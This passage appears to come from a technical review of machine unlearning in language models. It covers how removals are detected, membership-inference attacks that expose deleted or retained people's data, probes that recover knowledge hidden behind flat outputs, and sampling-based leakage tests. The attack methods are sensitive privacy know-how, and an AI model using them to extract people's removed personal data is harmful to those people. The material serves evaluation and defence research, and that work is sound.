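where a_i is the centred activation for reply i. Multiplying each a_i by v₁ reduces a reply from thousands of numbers to one. If unlearning has shifted the activations along this direction, the numbers from the original and unlearned models will have visibly different distributions.

After NPO, the shift was visible in the final layer of Yi-34B, even for replies to unrelated questions. After RMU, it was visible at layer 13, in the part of the layer that writes to the residual stream, but not in the final layer. This fits how RMU works, since it changes activations in the middle of the network.

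A classifier could detect RMU from activations near the output even though the projection onto v₁ showed no shift there. This is possible because v₁ captures the largest differences between replies, which may only reflect their subject. A small but consistent change in another direction would hardly affect the projection, but a classifier that uses all the activation values could find it. According to Papernotes, the researchers also separated the two versions of Zephyr-7B with supervised UMAP, a technique that draws a flat map of complex data. Supervised UMAP uses the correct labels to draw the map, so the clear separation is weaker evidence than the classifier's accuracy on new replies.

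### Finding a removed question among known ones

Someone can know that a developer has changed a model without knowing what material is missing. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tried to identify that material. They produced 258 unlearned models, evaluated four unlearning methods, and identified forgotten examples with up to 99 per cent accuracy. *FUMA*, an earlier manuscript by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, shows how much this figure depends on access to the weights.

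In the main experiments, each model had unlearned a single question and answer from either TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, or RWKU, a benchmark about real people. The models were trained to unlearn with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The examiner got five questions, knew that the model had unlearned exactly one, and had to choose which without access to the removed answer. The following results are for questions about a mixture of people.

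| What the examiner uses | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 20% |
| The model's answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| The model's loss on the question | 20% |
| The lowest loss over several generated answers | 23% |
| Change in loss from the original model | 49% |
| Size of the gradient | 41% |
| Size of the gradient in the LoRA weights, relative to the rest | 99% |

The answers alone barely helped to tell removed material from unseen material, because the models still wrote plausible replies. Loss alone did no better, because some questions are harder than others. Comparing the loss with the original model's loss removed this difference in difficulty and more than doubled the success rate.

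Mou and colleagues attribute the success of gradients to the shape of the loss. Unlearning by gradient difference raises the loss on one question while keeping it low on similar ones, which creates a narrow bump. The loss at the top of the bump may still be lower than the loss on an unrelated hard question, but the bump's sides are unusually steep. When they estimated the curvature of the loss, the questions chosen for removal stood out only after unlearning.

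The best attack still worked with many more candidates, finding the removed question among 1,000 of them 98 per cent of the time. The attack that used the lowest loss never succeeded with 50 or more. In another test, the researchers gave the best attack all 2,878 RWKU questions. It first picked the three most likely people, then ranked the questions about them, and it put the right question first for 27 of the 30 models.

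However, the 99 per cent figure probably overstates what an outsider could do with a typical released model. The attack measures the gradients of LoRA's added matrices separately. If a developer merged these matrices into the main weights before release, nobody could calculate the ratio. The gradients outside the LoRA weights gave only 33 per cent accuracy. Mou and colleagues found that the size of the LoRA matrices made little difference. They expect the attack to work after full fine-tuning, but did not test this.

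Their results also do not show that removed facts differ from unseen ones. The four wrong candidates are questions the model can still answer, so the attack distinguishes removed knowledge from retained knowledge. It would also rank one question first even if nothing had been removed from the model.

Mou and colleagues also tried entropy, reasoning that a forgotten question should produce a flatter distribution, but it did not outperform their main attacks. This is not surprising for a method based on gradient ascent, which can make a distribution more concentrated. Entropy may be more useful after RMU or NPO. According to Papernotes, Chen and colleagues identified forgotten data with more than 70 per cent accuracy from entropy and other output statistics.

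### Comparing removed items with unseen ones

In *U-LiRA*, an older test, the examiner compares removal with ignorance directly. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted it from a membership inference attack called LiRA, short for likelihood ratio attack. The examiner trains many "shadow models" for each item. Some learn the item and then unlearn it, while others never see it. If p is the probability a model gives to the correct label, the examiner converts it to

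φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

and fits one normal distribution to the values from the unlearned models and another to the values from the models that never saw the item. The model under investigation gives a value o. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model unlearned the item is

N(o; μ_u, σ_u²) / [N(o; μ_u, σ_u²) + N(o; μ_n, σ_n²)]

where N is the normal density, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for "unlearned" and "never seen".

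Suppose that models that were never trained on a particular photograph of a dog typically give the label "dog" a probability of 12 per cent, and models that unlearned it typically give 0.7 per cent. On the converted scale, these are about −2 and −5. If both standard deviations are 1 and the model being tested gives 1.1 per cent, or −4.5, the probability that it unlearned the photograph is 95 per cent, because its confidence in the right answer is much lower than is typical of models that were never trained on the photograph.

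Hayes and colleagues tested this on more than 10,000 unlearned classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. A simpler attack, which used one rule for all images, was less than 55 per cent accurate against the two best unlearning methods. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. A single rule performs worse because some images are easier than others for a network to recognise without having seen them.

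They fine-tuned a language model, Google's PaLM 2, on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses, with or without 300 additional examples. The additional examples included 100 pieces of personal information, such as the salary of a "Jane Doe", and 100 strings of random characters. They used two unlearning methods, gradient ascent on the forget set and further training on the retain set. U-LiRA used the loss on each example in place of φ.

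After ten rounds of unlearning, U-LiRA could still distinguish removed personal data from data the model had never seen with close to 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the model was trained further on the retain set, U-LiRA's accuracy on random strings was lowest after two rounds, then rose back to its level before unlearning by the tenth. Hayes and colleagues attribute this rise to over-unlearning, in which the loss on an item becomes so high that the item is identifiable.

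They then tried to prevent overshooting by no longer training on each random string once its log-probability had fallen to the average for models that never saw it. The probability of many strings kept falling anyway, because training on the remaining strings affected them too. U-LiRA still told removed strings from unseen ones with more than 75 per cent accuracy.

For one CIFAR-10 image, the two groups of shadow models were clearly different, yet U-LiRA missed the removal in ten of the 100 models that had unlearned it. Chance differences in training had made those ten resemble models never trained on the image. The test can also fail if the values do not follow a normal distribution. In an artificial example with two separate peaks, it scored about 58 per cent, while a version that estimated the shape of the distribution from the data scored nearly 80. A detector may therefore fail because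 of a poor statistical assumption, even when a measurable difference exists.

### A three-way test

Most real examiners could not train dozens of models for every item. *SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition held under more realistic conditions. Participants had to decide whether a fact was retained, forgotten or never used in training. The facts came from *FAME* (2025), a set of invented biographies of actors, each containing 20 facts, and the models were versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The organisers used five methods to make the models unlearn facts: fine-tuning, gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and preference optimisation. They did not reveal which method they had used on which model, and they ran the submitted programs on additional models the participants had never had access to.

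The main score was macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three classes. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the detector's predictions of that class that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases of that class that it finds).

*Eraserhead at SVELA*, by Berta and Cerquitelli, describes a system that used only the logits. It recorded the average, spread, extremes and entropy of the model's output at each token of a short reply, summarised these over the reply, and gave the summaries to a classifier. Across both tasks and model sizes, its macro-F1 was between 0.28 and 0.33, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for the official baseline. The winning system also used the model's internal activations, but its best score was only 0.356.

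The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter models when participants classified whole identities, using all 20 questions about each actor. According to the organisers, 64 per cent of the dataset was retained, 16 per cent forgotten and 20 per cent never used. These shares determine the last two rows, which show what a person could score without looking at the model.

| | Macro-F1 | Retained | Forgotten | Never used |
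|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning system | 0.356 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Berta and Cerquitelli | 0.328 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Official baseline | 0.285 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Random guesses in those shares | 0.333 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Always "retained" | 0.260 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The winning system was only slightly better than random guessing, and its best score on individual facts, 0.335, was practically the same as guessing. The baseline almost always answered "retained". It used only the average logit at each token, which is a weak measure of confidence because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

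Savelli and colleagues conclude that retained facts are comparatively easy to identify, while forgotten and unseen facts are hard to tell apart because unlearning makes answers about forgotten facts resemble those about unseen ones. Their conclusion about forgotten and unseen facts is plausible, but the scores give little support to the claim that retained facts are easier to identify. Retained facts were four times as common as forgotten ones, and always answering "retained" would have produced a higher F1 score for that class than any of the systems achieved.

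The near-failure on retained facts suggests that the resemblance between removal and ignorance was not the only problem. Hayes and colleagues also ran a three-way version of U-LiRA on images. It identified retained items easily, and most of its errors came from confusing forgotten items with unseen ones. The small SVELA models may not have learned the biographies well, some of the unlearning methods may have removed very little, or the classifiers may not have worked on unfamiliar models.

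Preference optimisation was slightly easier to detect than the other methods. Savelli and colleagues suggest that this is because it is the only one that teaches the model to say it does not know the answer.

### Why detection succeeds in some studies and not in others

The studies gave their detectors very different advantages.

| | Chen and colleagues | Mou and colleagues | Hayes and colleagues | Savelli and colleagues |
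|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with | The original model | Retained questions | Unseen items | Retained and unseen facts |
| Unlearning method known | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Original model available | Yes, for training | Only for the change in loss | The examiner trains similar ones | Not supplied |
| Labelled examples | Yes | Not needed | Yes, for every item | Yes |
| Best accuracy or score | Over 99% | 99% | About 80% on personal data | Macro-F1 of 0.356 |

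Detection seems to depend heavily on knowing which unlearning method was used, because methods leave different traces. A detector trained to detect NPO's damaged writing may not flag a small model after RMU. Under SVELA's rules, a classifier had to work for five methods without information about which one had been used.

Access to the original model helps because it shows how hard each question was before unlearning. Mou and colleagues' success rate rose from 20 to 49 per cent when they could compare the original and unlearned models' losses. Developers who publish a model's weights and later replace them with an unlearned version let anyone make this comparison. A company that offers its model only through a chat service can withdraw the old version, although users may have saved its replies.

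Labelled examples are easiest to obtain when the examiner can repeat the developer's procedure. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested an attack on Pythia-70m, a very small language model fine-tuned to classify text. The overall F1 score reached 0.74, far above the scores in SVELA. However, the paper tested the attack only against gradient ascent and NPO, and classifying texts by subject is a much narrower task than answering questions about 20 facts.

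An examiner can also combine evidence from several replies. A text detector correctly classified about 79 per cent of replies from Llama-3.1-8B after RMU. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over nine replies would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Questions about a single removed fact are harder to combine because they may all fail for the same reason, and combining them helps little if each provides almost no information. In SVELA, using all 20 questions about an actor raised the winning score for the larger models only from 0.334 to 0.356.

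### When removals are rare

Experiments usually contain many removed items, but a real examiner may have to find a few among thousands, which makes false alarms matter much more. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of removed facts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of unseen ones. If half of 1,000 facts have been removed and the rest are unseen, it flags 450 removed facts and 25 unseen ones, so about 95 per cent of its alarms are correct.

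Now suppose that the examiner asks about 1,000 people whom the model does not seem to know, and the developer has removed only ten of them. The detector flags nine of the ten, along with about 50 of the 990 whom the model never saw. Only 15 per cent of its alarms are correct. In general, the share is

tπ / [tπ + f(1 − π)]

where π is the share of removed items, t is the share of those that the detector flags, and f is the false-positive rate.

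Asking more questions about each person can reduce false positives. If the examiner asks five questions and requires at least three alarms to flag someone, the false-positive rate would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, provided the errors are independent. The examiner would then expect to flag all ten removed people and about one other. In practice the errors would not be independent. An unusual name, for instance, might cause a false alarm on every question about that person.

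A detector's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness for a search. A better measure is the share of removals it finds at a low, fixed false-positive rate. Mou and colleagues report 99 per cent accuracy, but that figure cannot go into this calculation because their examiner already knows that exactly one candidate is a removed question.

### Evidence on maximum-entropy methods

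None of these detection studies tested a method that trains a model towards a uniform output. Chen and colleagues used RMU and NPO, and the other groups' language-model experiments used gradient ascent, fine-tuning, KL minimisation and preference optimisation. The studies' accuracy figures therefore do not apply directly to maximum-entropy unlearning.

The nearest direct evidence comes from Zhai and colleagues, who compared losses on forgotten and unseen items after PALU. The forgotten items usually had the higher loss, both after PALU and in the retrained model. If an examiner treated unusually high loss as a sign of removal, much of that apparent signal would therefore come from the forgotten items being harder to predict even without unlearning.

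Mou and colleagues suggest that entropy-based unlearning might be harder to detect, though they did not test it. They mean a model that splits its probability between plausible alternatives, as an ignorant model might. But an examiner who can read the logits should easily recognise a fully uniform output without training a classifier. Mou and colleagues' gradient attack might also work, because flattening one answer while preserving its neighbours could create the same kind of bump in the loss.

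Methods that flatten the model's distribution only at the knowledge token would be harder to detect from average entropy. If unlearning raised the entropy at one token from 4 nats to 11.8, the average over a 40-token reply would rise by only 0.2 nats. The highest entropy in the reply would be a much clearer sign, unless the model refuses and never reaches that token.

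## What the signature reveals and what stays inside the model

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a particular disease, then removes one patient's record. Anyone who detects the removal learns that this person was a patient, even if the model reveals nothing else from the record. They may also guess that the person asked for the removal, which can itself be private.

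### Comparing a model before and after a removal

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure this kind of exposure, in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. They assumed that an outsider can query a classifier with the same record before and after a deletion and compare the class probabilities. The outsider trains a second, small classifier to recognise deletions, using shadow models built from similar data.

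In the main experiments, the researchers deleted each record by retraining from scratch, so the new model's ignorance of it was real. Comparing the original and retrained models still exposed the deletion. For a decision tree trained on Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income, the attack distinguished deleted records from records used to train neither model with an AUROC of 88 per cent. An ordinary membership inference test, which used only the original model, scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing. In this case, deleting the records made it easier to tell that they had been in the training data.

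The risk depended heavily on the type of model. Deleting one record can change the branches of a decision tree, but the attack scored only 51 per cent against a small neural network trained on the same data.

Real ignorance therefore protects a person only from outsiders who never had access to the earlier model. Comparing the models before and after deletion would probably reveal more if the deletion used maximum-entropy unlearning, because flattening a classifier's output on one deleted photograph changes it a great deal, while retraining may hardly change it.

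The attack failed when the model's owner released only the predicted label, or trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. It still worked when the owner released only the highest class probability.

*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, December 2025) builds a benchmark from 21 attacks and defences of this kind. It distinguishes between learning that an item was in the training data, reconstructing the item itself, and finding knowledge that the model still holds. Attacks designed for other neural networks also worked on language models after some adaptation, so the exposure is not limited to small classifiers. The existing defences were generally not robust.

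### The people whose data stays

Removing some people's data from a model can also make it easier to detect that the model was trained on other people's data. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, published in May 2026, applied an established membership inference test to image classifiers before and after retraining. On TinyImageNet, which has photographs in 200 classes, the test identified 72.3 per cent of the retained images as training data before the removal and 83.4 per cent afterwards. On three other datasets, the figure rose by about 7 to 11 percentage points.

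These percentages cover only the retained images, so a test that had started to label more images of every kind as training data would show the same rise. The study's own attack is better evidence because it also has to recognise images the model never saw. It compares the probability of the correct label before and after the removal. This probability tends to be high both times for a retained image, to start high and then fall for a removed image, and to be lower throughout for an unseen image. After retraining, the attack put 92.5 per cent of TinyImageNet images in the right group, but only 59 per cent of images from another collection, CINIC-10. Random guessing among the three groups would get a third right.

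The study relates its results to the "privacy onion" effect, in which removing the items most vulnerable to membership inference makes previously safe items vulnerable. For example, if two patients in a dataset have the same rare condition, removing one may make the other's record stand out more because it is now the only such case.

### What removals disclose about a developer

One removed record reveals little about the developer, but several may show a pattern. Mou and colleagues could often identify a removed question when they had the right access to the weights. If someone found many such questions, all concerning one lawsuit or one branch of biology, they would learn what the developer judged sensitive or had to remove. They would still have to guess the motive, since a court order, a copyright claim and a safety policy could all lead to the same removal.

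Precise unlearning methods may reveal more than crude ones about what a developer chose to remove. If a model's predictions are flat across an entire article about a company, an observer learns only that the article was a target. If the model discusses the company normally and its predictions flatten only at the name of one former employee, the observer learns that the developer wanted to remove that name.

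Unlearning methods also differ in how much they reveal about the fact. Exactly uniform probabilities contain no hint of the right answer, but gradient ascent can leave one. In the earlier five-token example, it reduced the probability of "Lisbon" to zero while the other cities kept their relative probabilities. An observer who expected a big city like Lisbon to be a common guess could notice that it was missing.

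### How information can survive behind a flat output

Although uniform probabilities contain no information about the answer, they are only the last step of the model's calculation. Just before it, the model represents its current state as a vector R, and its output stage converts this into logits:

z = WR + b

where W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. Suppose there is a direction v for which Wv has the same value for every token. Moving R along v then adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

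For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, all the logits are zero, and Wv is (2, 2, 2). A model could record that an author was born in Lisbon by moving R one step along v, and record Porto by moving it one step back. The logits would be (2, 2, 2) for Lisbon and (−2, −2, −2) for Porto. Both give each token a probability of one third, so nobody could learn the birthplace from the output probabilities, although someone who could read R would find it immediately.

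Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a general version of this. Their result uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let S be the sensitive content, C the text so far and Z the next token. If Wv differs from a constant by at most ε for any token, then under their assumptions

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

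I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

Here μ_S is the average position along v for a given content, N measures how widely these positions spread, and τ² is the variance of the random noise along v. The first line gives an upper limit on what the output can reveal, which falls to zero as ε does. The second gives a minimum for the information in R, and this minimum does not contain ε. So R can still represent content even when the output reveals nothing about it.

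The theorem shows that this can happen, not that any particular method causes it. A real vocabulary has far more tokens than R has dimensions, so R may have no exactly invisible direction. In that case, only one value of R could produce an exactly uniform output, so R could not vary with the removed fact. Any remaining information would have to be in earlier layers or at earlier tokens, and the later layers would no longer pass it on.

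A model that was not trained on the material has no knowledge of it in any layer, apart from what can be inferred from other sources. Its activations are therefore a useful baseline for comparison with those of an unlearned model.

### Measuring what remains

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) looked for remaining information with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They trained one probe on the original model's activations and another on the unlearned model's to identify which TOFU questions belonged to the forget set. The training also pushed the two probes to make the same predictions.

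Let Y record whether a question is in the forget set, and let B and U be the activations of the original and unlearned models. The information in each can be divided into two parts:

I(Y; B) = information only in B + shared information

I(Y; U) = information only in U + shared information

Goel and colleagues call the part found only in B "unlearned knowledge" and the shared part "residual knowledge". The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

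| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

All five unlearning methods passed TOFU's own test, but the resulting models' activations differed widely. In a balanced test with equal error rates for both groups, a probe with 0.41 bits of information would classify about 86 per cent of questions correctly. With 0.08 bits it would classify about 67 per cent correctly, and with the retrained model's 0.002 bits about 53 per cent, which is close to guessing.

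The exact values may be inaccurate. For every method, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total, the information in the original model, but the sums in the table range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The ranking is more convincing, since it was similar for two other model families.

It is also unclear how much of this information concerns the removed facts. A probe can identify forget-set questions without recovering any answers, and it may be responding partly to traces of the unlearning itself. But further training or direct changes to the activations can restore some removed knowledge, and Goel and colleagues found that models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to this.

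Output entropy was a poor guide to what remained in the model. Forget quality rose from 0.72 to 0.77 when the researchers made the RMU model decline questions on which its output had high entropy, and to 0.83 when it instead declined questions that both probes confidently assigned to the forget set. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that tests of a network's outputs often miss information about the forgotten labels in its intermediate layers.

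### Probes that write out the answer

In their 2026 study, Reisizadeh and colleagues tested whether the facts themselves remained in an unlearned model. For each layer, they trained a new output stage as a probe to produce the forget-set answers from that layer's activations. They used 80 per cent of the forget set for training and the rest for testing.

One question, based on a BBC news article, asked for the year of a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks, the probes usually recovered more than the models' answers revealed. They recovered a great deal after RMU, even though RMU left the least residual knowledge in the study by Goel and colleagues, so the amount that seems to remain depends on the method used to measure it.

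The main results are harder to interpret because they don't include probes of a retrained model. A probe can get some answers right by guessing, just as a model can. If the researchers split the questions at random, the probe would also have trained on other answers about the same authors, and some of those could help it with the test questions.

The study proposes a repair called PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression). While the model is unlearning, probes at several layers keep learning to extract the forget set, and the model learns to make them fail. Its loss is

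forget loss + α(retain loss) − β(probe loss)

so the model benefits when even the best available probe does badly. In the stag-party example, the model answered 2012 and the probe produced "2 Silicon Valley techies".

On TOFU, 26.7 per cent of the original model's answers implied the correct one. PARS reduced this to 13.0 per cent and the next-best method to 15.6 per cent, so the paper overstates PARS's result by calling it "perfect" forgetting.

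PARS may also leave its own signature. A membership inference score, which is lower when text looks less like training data, was −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 after other unlearning methods, but −104.6 after PARS. The researchers count the lowest score as the best, but a value so far from the others could make the forgotten items easy to find.

The two studies show that a model can pass tests of its outputs while its activations still contain information about the forget set. Neither tested a method with a uniform target, so their figures don't show how much information maximum-entropy unlearning would leave behind.

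### Correct answers among many samples

A model can also disclose a fact through its ordinary output if the right answer keeps a small probability. Many tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so produces only one answer. Chat services usually sample from the distribution, and users can ask again. If each sample is correct with probability p, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct is

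1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer with a probability of 2 per cent will rarely appear in a single reply, but it has a 92 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 128 replies. A long answer may also appear this way, because the model often produces the rest with high confidence once it has sampled the first sensitive token.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a measure of unlearning. They score each reply for how much it discloses, and leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. If each reply either leaks the answer or doesn't, and c of n sampled replies leak, the estimate for one question is

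1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no leak. The researchers sampled 200 replies to each question and used another model to judge whether a reply implied the correct answer. These are some of their results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after removing a tenth of TOFU's authors.

| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
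|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Retrained | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| NPO with lower entropy | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

The retrained model had never seen the authors, but for 62 per cent of the questions the judging model marked at least one of its 128 replies correct. Some plausible guesses are bound to be right. In another test, the researchers asked for the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly 666. A model retrained without the article gave the right answer, 669, in one of 64 replies. The judging model's mistakes also add up. If it wrongly accepted one reply in 200, it would report a false leak in almost half of all sets of 128 replies.

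A correct answer among many replies is therefore weak evidence that the model still has the knowledge. The score has to be compared with a retrained model's score for the same number of replies. With 128 replies, the NPO model scored 12 percentage points higher than the retrained model, which suggests that some knowledge remained.

The researchers' own method, RULE (unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method of the same name), repeatedly samples replies from the model and adds those that leak to the forget set. Its score of 0.04 is the best by their standard but far below what real ignorance produces. Someone who knew the right answers could notice that the model almost never gave them, even by luck.

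Fully uniform output would leak very little this way. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a one-token answer would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in 128 samples. If a method spread the probability evenly over just 50 plausible tokens, the right one would have a 92 per cent chance of appearing. But each of the other 49 would be just as likely to appear, so someone who did not already know the answer could not pick it out.

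### Lowering entropy on the forget set

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, responded to the same problem by making the output less uniform. They had tested a version of Llama 2 whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. The removal seemed to have worked under greedy decoding, but when they sampled replies, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. The true probability may be lower than the upper bound. Even 1,024 replies without a leak give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.3 per cent.

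Their method adds two terms to an existing unlearning loss such as NPO:

unlearning loss + λ_f H(forget set) + λ_r H(retain set)

H is the average entropy over the tokens of an answer. The weight λ_f is positive, so training lowers the entropy on the forget set, whereas maximum-entropy unlearning raises it. The weight λ_r is slightly negative, which keeps the model's other answers varied.

Suppose that after NPO, a model gives a harmless wrong answer with 60 per cent probability and the true one with 2 per cent. Lowering the entropy can push the wrong answer towards 100 per cent and the true one towards zero, so that the model gives the same reply when asked again. As Scholten and colleagues increased λ_f, the variety of answers to forget-set questions approached zero. Their system can also switch to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence passes a threshold.

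This depends on whether the unlearning loss has already made another answer more likely than the true one. If the true answer is still the most likely, lowering the entropy can make the model more certain of it. In the tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, adding the entropy term to NPO slightly increased leakage for every number of replies they reported.

Even when entropy minimisation works, it leaves a signature: the model's answers hardly vary. Xu and colleagues found that a model's most likely token for an invented fact had an average probability of 0.25. A model that uncertain about an author's birthplace would give the same answer ten times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After entropy minimisation, it would do so almost every time. Models also repeat themselves when they know a fact or have learned a standard refusal, so an examiner would again need the model's answers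 about invented authors as a baseline.

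## When removal is mistaken for ignorance or for knowledge

Most people who judge a model have neither a retrained copy nor a list of invented authors to compare it with. An evaluator typically has a test score, a user has one answer, and an automatic safeguard relies on an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Unlearning can make each of these misleading.

### Calibration error after removal

Suppose an unlearned model gives every option in a four-option test a probability of 25 per cent. If each option is right equally often, the model will appear well calibrated. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

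ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Every answer falls into the same bin, where accuracy and confidence are both about 25 per cent, so the error is close to zero.

A really ignorant model could easily be worse calibrated, because it will usually give one option a higher probability than the others. If it chooses that option with an average confidence of 45 per cent and is right 30 per cent of the time, its calibration error is at least 0.15. Base models may avoid this, since their guesses tend to be well calibrated, but post-training often makes assistants overconfident. An evaluator who compared the two models by calibration would then prefer the one with suppressed knowledge.

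Measurements of calibration error after unlearning are hard to find, so this remains a prediction. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) gives some idea of the calibration errors to expect from large models on factual statements, half of them true and half false. The error was 0.144 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.077 for the base version of Gemma 4 31B. Dividing Qwen's logits by a temperature of 1.6 reduced its error to 0.062.

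Changing the temperature does not affect a uniform output, because equal logits stay equal when they are all divided by the same number. An evaluator who can set the temperature could therefore check whether a model's calibration error changes with it. The error should change if the model is guessing, while it stays near zero if the model's output is uniform.

### Separating suppression from ignorance

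Other figures from the same test are more informative than the calibration error. A uniform model has exactly 25 per cent confidence on every question, whereas a guessing model might have 30 per cent on one and 70 per cent on another whose wrong options are obviously silly. The evaluator can also check the total probability on the option letters. Scoring software often compares only the letters A to D, which hides the probability on all other tokens. A uniform distribution over 128,000 tokens gives the four letters a combined probability of 0.003 per cent, while an ignorant model that has learned the format should give them nearly 100 per cent.

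Open-ended questions can expose the difference without access to probabilities, since a uniform model writes gibberish where an ignorant one guesses or refuses.

A score well below chance points to suppression, because a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if it has some information about which answer is right. On 1,000 questions, random guessing will rarely produce a score below 22 per cent, so a score of 10 per cent would probably reflect suppression, unless the questions were designed around common misconceptions.

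*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tests how well answer accuracy distinguishes suppressed knowledge from ignorance. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birthplaces of invented people, each born in one of 12 cities. Kaleem then made some copies unlearn 48 of the people while keeping the lower layers frozen, which preserved whatever those layers had encoded about the birthplaces. Other models never learned about those 48 people. Answer accuracy barely distinguished the suppressed models from the untaught ones, with an AUROC of 52 to 55 per cent.

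The probability of the correct city separated them much better. Its logarithm averaged −9.0 in the untaught GPT-2 model, but −28 and −46 in the two suppressed ones. Ordinary NPO, with no frozen layers, gave −33 and −36. Part of the drop was general damage, because NPO also lowered the probability of the assigned cities for people whom none of the models had learned about. But in every unlearned model, the drop was larger for the forgotten people.

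The untaught model's figure is surprisingly low. Guessing evenly among the 12 cities would have given −2.5, so the model was probably often very confident in a wrong city. A model that is really ignorant can therefore be very badly calibrated.

Kaleem did not test a maximum-entropy method, and the same measure might not detect one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so uniform output would give the correct city a log-probability of −10.8, not far from the untaught model's −9.0. For Qwen3, the two figures would be about −11.9 and −11.4. A uniform model would still stand out because its value would be the same for every person.

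### Chance scores on hazardous-knowledge tests

Accuracy matters most in work on WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark about hazardous subjects. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) applies the usual rule that lower accuracy means more successful forgetting, with random guessing at 25 per cent. Under this rule, a model that falls below chance is rated better than one that guesses at random. The rule also encourages evaluators to expect an ignorant model to score 25 per cent, which may be too low.

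One reason is that some of the questions test harmless knowledge. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people reviewed 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them not to be dangerous. The model in the study, Gemma 2 9B, originally scored 58 per cent on the test. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, its score would be

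(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

If it could answer all 20, the score would be 37 per cent.

Another reason is that models can learn the answers elsewhere. *SHRED* (2026) searched the benchmark's collection of texts to be forgotten for keywords from the correct answers. At least one keyword appeared for 93 per cent of the biology questions but only 46 per cent of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model retrained without these texts could therefore still know many of the answers.

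Some answers may also be guessable from their form. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 21 cybersecurity questions on which an attack had restored some of an unlearned model's accuracy, and found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of them. The sample is small, but an ignorant model that favoured long, detailed answers would beat chance on such questions. A score of exactly 25 per cent on the cybersecurity test may therefore mean that unlearning has removed harmless knowledge or disrupted ordinary guessing.

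The best available examples of real ignorance are the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. To reduce the influence of guessable answers, they also prepared one subset of WMDP's biology questions that excludes the guessable ones and another in which the model has to complete a statement.

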